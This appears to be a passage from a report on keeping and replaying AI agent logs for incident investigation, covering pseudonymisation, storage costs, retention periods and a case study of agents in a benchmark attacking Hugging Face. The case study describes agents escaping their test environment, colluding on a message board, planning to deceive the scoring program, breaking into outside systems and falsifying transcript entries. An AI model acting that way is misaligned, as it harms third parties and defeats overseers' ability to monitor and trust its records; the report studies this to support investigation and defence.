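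In March, Wang had also ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to work out with the plaintiffs how to protect the users' identities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected texts.

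### Removing names and messages

The publishers only needed to read and search the logs. An investigator rerunning B also needs the model to respond as it did originally, and its response depends on the full text of the record.

Redacting data before storage can work well for narrower purposes. Chronicle, the recording software by Chawla and Koul, removes secrets before it saves anything and preserves the structure that its tests check. A test of whether a capped trading tool would block a recorded order needs the order's size but not the customer's name. Removing passwords is also fairly harmless. A dummy password that works on the test copy of the register can replace the real one, and B's decision probably didn't depend on the real password.

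Keller's email is different. Because it contains health data, it would be among the first things a privacy officer removed. But it is also the only text in the context that explains why she had no recent orders. Without it, B's deletion follows sensibly from A's note, and an investigator might conclude that B never had a reason to spare her record. Removing only her name causes a similar problem, because B can no longer connect the email with the entry in the register. With invented figures:

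| What B receives | Reruns in which B deletes Keller's record |
|---|---:|
| Full context | 40 of 100 |
| Email without her name | 70 of 100 |
| No email | 75 of 100 |

An investigator with only the last version would greatly overestimate how likely the deletion was. The sender's name on a message can also matter. In the experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models responded very differently to the same wrong claim depending on its apparent source, so a tool that removes senders' names could change B's behaviour even if it left the text of every message unchanged.

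Consistent pseudonyms do less damage. Keller becomes Anna Berger in the email, the note, the order history and the test copy of the register, so B can still connect these records. If the investigator forgets to change the register, B looks up Anna Berger, finds nothing and may conclude that the supplier no longer exists. Likewise, moving all dates by 90 days preserves the effect of the twelve-month rule in A's note only if the current date moves too.

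Sometimes the name itself causes the incident. Suppose another deleted supplier is called Muster GmbH. *Muster* is German for "sample", so B may have mistaken the entry for test data. Replacing the name with an ordinary pseudonym would remove this cause from the record, with no sign that it had been there.

While the original text still exists, the investigator can measure what a pseudonymised version does to B. Suppose B deletes valid records in 62 of 100 reruns with the original names and in 60 of 100 with pseudonyms. The margin of error for the difference between two rates, with n reruns each, is

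1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

which comes to 13.5 percentage points here. The pseudonyms could therefore be changing B's behaviour by more than 10 points in either direction. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the investigator would need about 730 reruns of each version. The comparison also has to include the neutral note, because pseudonyms could leave one rate unchanged and shift the other.

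### Pseudonyms can fail to hide people

Even a record that replays well under pseudonyms may still identify people. Suppose the register has 4,200 suppliers, each with ten orders spread at random over 250 working days. Someone who knows four of Keller's delivery dates can search the pseudonymised order histories for them. The chance that a particular other supplier also has orders on all four days is

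(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (250 × 249 × 248 × 247) ≈ 0.0000013

The chance that any of the other 4,199 suppliers also matches is therefore about 0.6 per cent. Keller's haulier could almost certainly find her record, and with it the email about her illness. Moving all the dates by the same number of days would help little, because the intervals between them would stay the same.

Free text is at least as difficult. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data supposedly made safe. One paper they cite, *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin and colleagues, 2025), found that a commercial tool for removing personal data failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a collection of medical questions. This result comes from medical questions rather than agent logs, but a mailbox contains the same kind of incidental detail about people's lives.

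In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data need not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in them. Pseudonymised records might therefore not be personal data for an outside investigator, unless they are as easy to match as Keller's order dates. They would still be personal data for the manufacturer, because it holds the list of real names.

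### Keeping the text but restricting access

Encryption protects the record without changing its text, so it doesn't affect replay as long as someone can produce the key. The manufacturer can divide the key among several parties by the secret-sharing method described earlier. If each run has its own key, destroying that key makes the run and all its backups unreadable. A separate key for each person would let the manufacturer honour Keller's request for erasure without losing the whole run, but destroying her key would leave the same gap in the context as removing her email.

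Encrypted contexts remain personal data for whoever can decrypt them, so encryption does not settle how long the manufacturer may keep them. Storing only hashes reveals less, but an investigator cannot rerun anything from hashes and can only use them to check a surviving copy, as with Sharif's log format.

A secure facility lets investigators work with the original text and take away only the results. For B, the results could be two numbers, such as 62 deletions with A's note and 8 with the neutral one. OpenAI set up something similar for its training data. According to the publishers' filing, it was a single room in San Francisco with laptops supplied by OpenAI, and using it took dozens of emails and calls and repeated cross-country flights. Such an arrangement may be acceptable in a case about millions of articles, but a firm with 38 missing suppliers could hardly afford it.

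The room is also not enough for a hosted model, because each rerun sends B's context to the provider. 200 reruns could leave 200 more copies of Keller's email in the provider's ordinary logs. The investigator should send the reruns through a zero-retention account and save the results inside the facility. Zero data retention is a useful safeguard here, although it can make an investigation impossible if nobody else kept the text.

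When the manufacturer has to erase text, it can leave a deletion marker that records the text's position, type and length and when it was erased. This prevents the kind of argument that arose over OpenAI's substituted conversations, because everyone can see how much is missing. The marker also lets the investigator run a rough test by filling the gap with each of twenty plausible emails in turn and rerunning B several times with each. If B deletes Keller's record in 35 to 45 per cent of reruns whatever the email contains, the missing text hardly matters. If the rates range from 5 to 90 per cent, the investigator can't answer the question from the remaining record.

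| Safeguard | Playback | Re-execution | Counterfactual rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Works, with gaps in the text | Tests an altered context | May hide a cause or create one |
| Consistent pseudonyms | Works | Approximate, so needs a comparison with the original | Works if the test copy uses the same pseudonyms and the names played no part |
| Hashes only | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
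| Encryption | Unaffected while the key exists | Unaffected while the key exists | Unaffected while the key exists |
| Secure facility | Unaffected | Needs a connection to the model | Needs the model and a copy of the outside systems |
| Deletion marker | Works, with a visible gap | Only for calls without the missing text | Gives a range of possible results |

### Whether to keep full contexts at all

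One argument against keeping full records is that they are rarely needed. If one run in 100,000 leads to an investigation, a deployer has to store the text of the other 99,999 to be sure of having the right one. The people in those texts bear the risk of a leak, and most of them get nothing in return. A company also can't guarantee that the records will be used only to investigate incidents. OpenAI had told its users that it would delete their chats, but a court ordered it to keep them for a lawsuit that involved almost none of those users. Deletion protects people more reliably than pseudonyms, which can fail, or restricted access, which employees can abuse, because nobody can steal or subpoena deleted text.

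The best reply is that deleting contexts also harms the people it is supposed to protect. Without B's context, Keller can't show that the agent had her email and deleted her record anyway. Erasing that context keeps her illness from strangers, but it also shields the manufacturer from her claim. The manufacturer can't keep only the runs that matter, because it learned of the agent's deletions days later. Keller's email was already in the manufacturer's mailbox, so if the manufacturer stores B's contexts itself, it adds copies and may keep her information longer, but it does not give her diagnosis to another company.

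This reply is convincing for agents that can do lasting damage, if the deployer holds the text, encrypts it and deletes it after people have had a fair chance to notice any harm. It is much less convincing for a provider that stores the contexts of all its customers, because most of the data that only the provider can record contains no personal text. For an agent that books meeting rooms, the objection is stronger than the reply, and a list of the agent's actions is enough.

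## How much to store and for how long

Deployers have to store every run for weeks or months to give people a fair chance to notice harm. The cost of storing text logs depends mainly on how often they repeat the same content.

### Saving each addition once

Take a run of 200 steps in which every step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and count 4 bytes per token, about the length of an average token of English text. The simplest log saves the whole context at every call. The first call has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 400,000, which adds up to

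2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens

or about 161 MB. An incremental log saves only what each step adds, so it takes up 200 × 2,000 × 4 bytes, or 1.6 MB. It loses nothing, since software can rebuild the context of any call by joining the additions up to that point.

A large service that keeps a million runs a day for 183 days each (about the EU's six-month minimum) would need 29 petabytes of storage for full contexts or 293 terabytes for incremental logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists ordinary storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) per hour, or roughly 2 cents a month. At that rate, full contexts would cost about $548,000 a month and incremental logs $5,450. The manufacturer, with perhaps a thousand runs a day, would pay $548 a month for full contexts or $5.45 for incremental logs.

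These rates may rise. Hard drives and solid-state drives have doubled in price because AI data centres need so much storage, according to *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026). NetApp, a storage company, now charges up to 40 per cent more for its hard-drive systems, according to *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026). If cloud rates also doubled, the manufacturer's incremental logs would cost $11 a month.

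Writing many small files can cost more than storing them. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per thousand writes, so a service that logs 200 million steps a day would pay $1,000 a day to save each step as a separate file, over five times its storage bill. Saving one file per run would cost it $5 a day. A harness that saves the file only when the run ends should first write each step to a local disk, so that it doesn't lose the record if it crashes.

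Archive storage is cheaper for records that people rarely open. Google Cloud's archive class costs about 0.12 cents per gibibyte a month, but Google bills every file for at least 365 days and charges 5 cents per gibibyte to read it. With that minimum, a record kept for six months costs 1.4 cents per gibibyte to store instead of 12. Reading one run costs almost nothing, but searching all 293 terabytes for similar failures would cost about $13,600. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists a minimum of 90 or 180 days, depending on the archive class. In two of these classes, AWS also bills 40 kilobytes of extra data per file, five times the size of one step in this example.

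### Compacted contexts, images and snapshots

An incremental log must also include a copy of the shortened history whenever the harness compacts the context. Suppose the harness compacts the context after steps 50, 100 and 150, reducing the history to 10,000 tokens each time. The three shortened histories add 120 KB, or 7.5 per cent, to the incremental log. Compaction also keeps later contexts short, so saving the full context at every call would take 47 MB instead of 161 MB.

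Images make a much bigger difference. An agent that operates a web browser may receive a screenshot at every step. If each screenshot is 500 KB, 200 of them add 100 MB to a run that has 1.6 MB of text, and the large service's bill rises by about $341,000 a month. If the harness kept every image in the context and saved the whole context at each call, a single run would take up 10 GB.

The storage needed for environment snapshots depends on how many runs share each one. If the supplier register holds 4,200 entries of 10 kilobytes each, one copy takes up 42 MB. Copying it before each of the manufacturer's thousand daily runs would take 7.7 terabytes over 183 days, while copying it nightly would take 7.7 gigabytes, plus the log of changes between copies.

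Deployers have to take some snapshots almost immediately. Coding agents often work in a container, a temporary isolated environment with its own files. OpenAI deletes the files in a container it hosts when the container expires, so the deployer has to copy them before then.

### A race against deletion

A record survives only if someone asks for it before the holder deletes it:

d + h < R

Here d is the delay between the run and the discovery of the harm, h is the time it takes to trace the harm to a run and deliver a preservation request, and R is the retention period.

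Suppose B deletes the supplier records on 1 March and nobody notices for 45 days, until a payment falls due on 15 April. If logs are kept for only 30 days, the log of the deletion is gone on 31 March, but if they are kept for six months (183 days), the manufacturer has until 31 August to ask for it.

In close cases, the time h can determine whether a record still exists when the request is ready. If someone notices the missing suppliers after 20 days, the firm takes another eight days to suspect an agent, and its lawyers take four more to write the request, a record kept for 30 days will have been deleted two days earlier. The firm should therefore ask for a broad set of records immediately and work out later which it needs.

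If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the average delay is μ, the share of incidents that people discover within the retention period is

1 − e^(−R/μ)

The table applies this formula to three invented averages.

| Retention period | Average delay of 10 days | Average delay of 45 days | Average delay of 180 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 95% | 49% | 15% |
| 90 days | 100% | 86% | 39% |
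| 183 days | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Nobody seems to have published figures on how long agents' failures go unnoticed. The closest comparison is with computer intrusions. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, warns that intruders can stay undetected for "a substantial period of time", but gives no figures. Companies that investigate agent incidents could help by publishing when each failed run took place and when the failure was discovered, which would reveal little else.

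Some harms will take longer than 45 days to notice. Chan and colleagues describe an agent meant to continually find, interview and hire the candidates who will contribute most to a company over the long term. If the agent is biased, the bias may be hard to find in any one decision, and the worst effects may show only across many companies. Chan and colleagues think such harms may require long-term tracking of how people use agents.

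Records from different agents also expire at different times. If agent B reads a note 100 days after agent A wrote it, and the manufacturer notices the damage 45 days later, B's record is 45 days old and A's is 145. A 90-day rule would preserve the record of B's run, which did the damage, but A's record, which may explain it, would already be gone. The workspace software could prevent this by renewing the retention period of A's record whenever another agent reads the note, provided each file carries the identifier of the run that wrote it.

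### What providers keep by default

The large model providers' default retention periods are mostly about a month. The table draws on OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Additional usage policies* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Service | What the company stores | How long |
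|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, logs for detecting abuse | May include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Responses interface | Response data | At least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off |
| OpenAI agents interface | The agent's stored state | Until someone deletes it |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, content flagged as a violation | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
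| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Only prompts from suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

For the deletions discovered after 45 days, an investigator would have ten days left to request the Gemini API's logs, and most of the other copies would already be gone. "Up to 30 days" is only a maximum, so an investigator can't count on finding anything on day 29. Even a surviving copy may be unavailable, because Google says it uses these Gemini logs solely to enforce its policies.

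According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has required at least 30 days of retention for its strongest models since June 2026. The requirement covers Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, and applies even to most customers who otherwise have zero data retention. The company explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for instance when someone sends hundreds of slightly different prompts hoping one will work.

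The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that some customers can now keep this data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies, as long as Anthropic's systems can monitor it for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. Both companies designed these systems to catch misuse, but a deployer could also use the stored data to investigate incidents if it chose a long enough retention period.

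Deployers that need logs for longer than their provider keeps them have to make their own copies. OpenAI's compliance platform for business customers keeps logs for 30 days, so companies have to download them continuously to have a longer record. Google has made this easier for developers. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, it now logs requests and responses in the customer's own project by default for the Interactions interface, and for the older Generate Content interface in projects created since 26 October 2026.

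Guidance for deployers tends to allow longer retention for lists of events than for full contexts. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs used in incident investigations for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. Its basic fields include the time, several identifiers, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome, but not the context. A developer might easily treat full contexts as debugging logs and delete them after two weeks.

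OMB's memorandum requires American government agencies to keep their security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rule it replaced required 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a paper by Splunk, which sells log software. OMB dropped that rule because keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had proved impractical and too expensive for most agencies. The new minimum covers details such as who acted and which objects they accessed, changed or destroyed. Logs that met it would record B's deletions but not the text of A's note.

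An agency might even be free to destroy the contexts early. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* describes some AI records as "transitory", meaning an agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them. An official could reasonably treat the contexts of a finished run as transitory, at least until somebody complains about the result.

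### Extending the period after an incident

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest a longer default for agents whose failures are more likely or more serious, which could include agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account or read material about weapons. They don't specify a number of days, but they recommend practices similar to Anthropic's, which set a default of 30 days and a period of two years for flagged violations.

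Their longer period depends partly on the agent's tools, so it would probably cover an agent that can delete a supplier register. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses does not cover such an agent. The extension after an incident is less reliable, because it works only if someone notices the harm before the default period ends. With a 30-day default, the extension would have come 15 days after the logs of the 1 March deletions expired.

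Providers already make exceptions of this kind. Anthropic, for example, deletes the data from its covered models after the minimum period unless the data is under a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. But Anthropic decides what counts as a safety investigation, so a customer with missing suppliers would still need a contractual right to stop the deletion.

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion. For agents, it should cover more than the run that did the damage. The manufacturer would need to preserve all runs that used the register or the shared workspace, the backups and change logs of both, and the harness code from that period. The text of every run from the past 183 days would come to 293 gigabytes and cost about $5.45 a month to store. Privacy is a better reason than cost to narrow the hold once the investigator knows which runs matter.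 The manufacturer should also ask the provider how long the model will remain available.

### Keeping less

A deployer can also reduce the volume by discarding some records early. The table shows the effect on the large service's incremental logs at Google Cloud's ordinary rate. The shares of flagged and high-risk runs and the size of a summary are assumptions.

| What the service keeps | Text stored | Cost per month | Incidents it can't replay |
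|---|---:|---:|---|
| Every run for 183 days | 293 TB | $5,450 | Those discovered later |
| A random 1% of runs for 183 days | 2.9 TB | $55 | Nearly all one-off incidents |
| The 2% of runs that a monitor flags, for 183 days | 5.9 TB | $109 | Those that looked normal at the time |
| The riskiest 5% for 183 days, the rest for 30 | 60 TB | $1,120 | Slow ones among agents rated low-risk |
| Every run for 30 days, then a 20-kilobyte summary | 51 TB | $950 | All slow ones |

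Random sampling is good for studying faults that recur. If software saves a random 1 per cent of runs, a fault that affects 300 runs has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of appearing in at least one saved run. The sample could also reveal the hiring agent's bias, because it contains ordinary decisions in their true proportions. But a 1 per cent sample would miss B's run 99 times in 100, and if the software sampled each run independently, it would save both A's and B's runs only once in 10,000 cases. Sampling whole workspaces would raise that to one in 100, because the software would keep or discard connected runs together.

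A service that keeps only flagged runs can lose incidents that its monitor doesn't recognise. B's run might not be flagged, since every deletion succeeded and deleting suppliers breaks no provider's usage policy. AWS advises against logging only errors because it is harder to reconstruct what happened without the successful operations. Keeping only flagged runs can also lose evidence of harms spread over many agents. Axios quotes OpenAI as saying that with more capable models, risks often emerge over time and not in a single prompt and response. By the time the pattern is visible, the service may have discarded the earliest runs because they looked harmless.

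Setting retention periods by risk tier is more sensible, but someone has to assign the tiers before anything goes wrong. A's job was to remove duplicates, which sounds harmless, so its record might be kept for only 30 days even if B's is kept for six months. A safer rule would place each agent in at least as high a tier as any agent that can read what it writes.

Replacing old records with summaries preserves an outline of slow incidents but makes it impossible to rerun them. A summary might record that B checked order dates and removed 38 inactive suppliers but omit the note. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warns against summaries that prove inadequate when an analyst starts to investigate. CISA also wants agencies to keep AI-generated output connected to the original record, so that others can check and challenge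 the output. A deployer that has deleted the original can't preserve that connection.

These methods make little sense for saving money on text. Switching from full contexts to incremental logs cuts the volume by 99 per cent, as much as discarding 99 of every 100 runs, and loses nothing. The savings on screenshots are large enough to matter, and a deployer could delete the images after 90 days but keep the text. An investigator could then still follow the agent's actions, but could not re-execute any call in which the model had received an image.

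Searching the records can also cost more than storing them. According to Zorz, CISA warns that loading everything into one analysis platform becomes expensive and fragile as the volume of data grows. The deployer can instead index a short list of events and leave the full contexts in cheap storage until an investigator needs them.

### The cost of reruns

Each rerun adds the cost of inference, the computation that produces the model's answers. In the 200-step example, the model reads 40.2 million tokens in one run. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens, ignoring output and discounts for repeated text, that run costs $40.20. Two hundred reruns, half with A's note and half with a neutral note, would cost $8,040. Storing the text of the original run for six months costs about 0.02 cents.

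A rerun from the middle still costs 75 per cent as much as a full one, because later calls have longer contexts. The investigator also needs four times as many reruns to halve the margin of error.

If one run in 100,000 leads to an investigation with 200 reruns, a large service's inference bill rises by only 0.2 per cent. But for an individual claimant such as Maria Keller, the $8,040 cost may be more than the lost orders were worth, and someone would also have to build the test copy of the register.

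Sampling only B's next output after it reads the note is far cheaper. If B read A's note at step 20, the context at that point has about 40,000 tokens, and 100 samples with each note would cost $8. If the two notes lead to clearly different plans, the investigator can rerun each version in full 20 times for about $1,600, and add more reruns only if the result is still unclear.

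## What the records allowed after the 2026 Hugging Face attack

Reading the records of an incident can cost far more than rerunning part of it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators used about $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI gave them, to analyse what the agents had written and done. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records they had and the gaps in them.

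The agents were taking an internal test, so OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer. It held the contexts, the harness and the model's weights, so nobody had to combine a provider's records with a customer's. Even so, the investigators could reconstruct the agents' actions much better than they could explain them.

### From a test to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help on a server that supplied software packages, and other agents found it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

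Agents on this message board soon found a shortcut to the secret codes. They expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. The program never checked the transcripts for the shortcut, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

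Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not at first know which model was behind them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Agents that escape their test environment don't send a run identifier, so investigators have to match whatever traces both sides kept.

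Nine days passed between the first break-in and this match, but METR did not receive its most complete set of transcripts until 15 August. If OpenAI had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, those from 8 July would have been gone on 7 August.

### Measuring what was missing

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. The copy held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

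OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR checked how much of the attack they covered by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages. Coverage came out at roughly 30 per cent, which meant that METR had studied less than a third of the relevant activity during its first two visits.

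For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent but not to a specific action, and could not attribute the last one. METR concludes that OpenAI's agents account for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture slightly over 90 per cent of that activity. Because the sample had only 100 messages, the Wilson interval for the share traced to an exact action is wide, from 86 to 97 per cent.

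The method is easy to copy. The manufacturer could draw 100 deletions from the supplier database's audit trail and check how many appear in its agents' transcripts. If 30 don't, either some transcripts are missing or something other than the agents is deleting supplier records.

But a sample from the board can't measure what happened elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through the package server. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and METR thinks these exchanges made up a small minority of the total.

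Most transcripts also have gaps. When an agent's container was reset, the agent and its transcript both lost the most recent work, though its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap, both written by an agent that later found posts of its own that it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity. Other transcripts stop too early. Three sampled messages were sent between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their writers' transcripts end.

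The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If an agent saw the time at steps a and b, the estimate for a step i between them is

tᵢ = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (i − a)/(b − a)

METR tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from neighbouring times. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method is weakest near the beginning and end of a transcript, where clock readings are rare.

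Errors of that size matter when one agent may have influenced another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. If the estimated times are off by an hour, they can't be used to tell whether the message came before the decision. Recording a timestamp would have added only a few bytes per action.

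Some gaps in the records concern the harness. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know. A log of when the harness started and stopped each run, and why, would probably have shown the cause.

Records of the early history are even sparser. On 6 July, two days before the new board appeared, OpenAI replaced the package server after an outage, which cleared an older message board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date, in which the agent finds a board that others are already using. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, and its chronology goes back to April, so more evidence may exist than METR received. An ordinary repair can still destroy evidence if nobody has recognised the incident yet. One of OpenAI's teams had seen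 message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the outage did not understand its importance.

### Letting a model read the transcripts

Like other text logs, these transcripts were cheap to store but expensive to read. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, search the whole collection for twelve kinds of behaviour and write more than a thousand pages of analysis.

The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

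GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. A second model from another company could have repeated at least the most important searches. METR thinks human readers would have made fewer errors, but they could not have covered the material in the time available.

### Playback without the model

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use Sol but could not query the internal model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

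| Kind of replay | Internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Possible, with gaps | Possible, with gaps |
| Re-execution | Impossible while the model is locked | Possible if the transcripts hold the full contexts and settings |
| Counterfactual rerun | Impossible while the model is locked | One model call at a time, unless someone builds copies of the outside systems |

METR does not report rerunning any of the recorded calls, and rerunning Sol alone would reveal little about the model that did most of the damage. METR's findings therefore rest on playing back the records to see who wrote what, who read it and what they did next.

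The replayed records contained many stated motives. METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring program, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. One agent explained that it continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." Either reason alone might have been enough, or the agent might have continued without either.

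OpenAI's figures strongly suggest that the unsolved tasks mattered. They made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. But agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort used the board more. The records can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a long run.

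An investigator with access to the model could restart some of the agents just before they joined the attack. One group would receive the original messages from other agents and another would receive neutral ones. Within each group, half the agents would have a solvable task. Testing the "GO" message alone would only require sampling the hesitant agent's next output 100 times with the message and 100 times with a neutral one. Replaying the attack would be much harder, because it involved hundreds of agents and live systems at several companies, and nobody can return those systems to their state on 11 July.

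In its own tests on a new version of the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. This is close to a counterfactual test, but it apparently used new runs rather than restarts from the recorded ones. OpenAI does not name the model. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

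The company also ran its current monitoring systems over recorded runs and concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Like the test of an approval check on B's recorded deletion, this test can show that an alarm would have gone off, but not what the agents would have done if someone had blocked them. OpenAI had also used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the test is a poor guide to how they would handle a different attack.

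### Why nobody could query the model

OpenAI (2026) explained only briefly on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access after the incident. OpenAI's technical report lists this among its response measures. The company reported that the model's weights were locked down by 23 July. It stopped all training and inference with the model on 25 July, four days before it agreed the terms of METR's investigation.

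The company had good reason to act quickly, because on 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters and it did not yet know how far they had got. But the measures that make sense for containing a model also prevent an investigator from testing it.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments that would address it, given unrestricted access. Transcripts alone can't settle whether the model knew that OpenAI's researchers would not approve of its behavior, or how far it would go to be able to claim success. To test the first, the paper proposes telling the model that the researchers will watch the test closely. Less misbehavior would be evidence that it knew they would not approve.

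The critics are more persuasive about tests that need no tools. Sampling the model's next output after the "GO" message only produces text, so OpenAI could run the model on an isolated machine and give investigators the results. Experiments on how far the model would go are riskier because they need a realistic environment, and the July agents broke out of one. OpenAI still has the weights, so both kinds of test are possible, but someone must also have permission to run them, as with a retired model. The company says it decides case by case which work with its models may resume.

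### Unaltered records can still be false

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7 per cent, so that the recorded command or its result differs from what happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but can't rule them out. An earlier AI search for deception had missed all the falsified entries.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the graders and monitors use different logs or OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after it was recorded. METR's account of the transcripts deserves more weight because it gives a count and examples.

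Many agents wanted to remove old log entries, and some edited log files in their own working environment. OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere, and METR found no case of an agent changing them. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach apparently protected them from later edits, but it did not help when the logging software received false information.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
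|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Nobody changed or deleted an entry through the normal system | Whether the entry was true, and whether an administrator got around the restriction |
| Hash chain, with the latest hash kept elsewhere | Whether anyone changed or removed an entry made before that hash | What the lost entry contained, and whether the surviving ones were true |
| Recording outside the agent's reach | The agent could not edit the log afterwards | Whether the agent controlled the information that reached the recorder |
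| Second record from an independent system | Whether two accounts of the same action agree | Anything that neither system saw |

Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions, usually for a fixed period. A hash chain like the one in Sharif's format reveals damage but doesn't prevent it. A chain alone also can't reveal that entries are missing from the end, which matters for transcripts that stop too early. If someone removes the last 100 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 900 still form a valid chain. Detecting the loss requires a copy of the final hash, or at least the number of entries.

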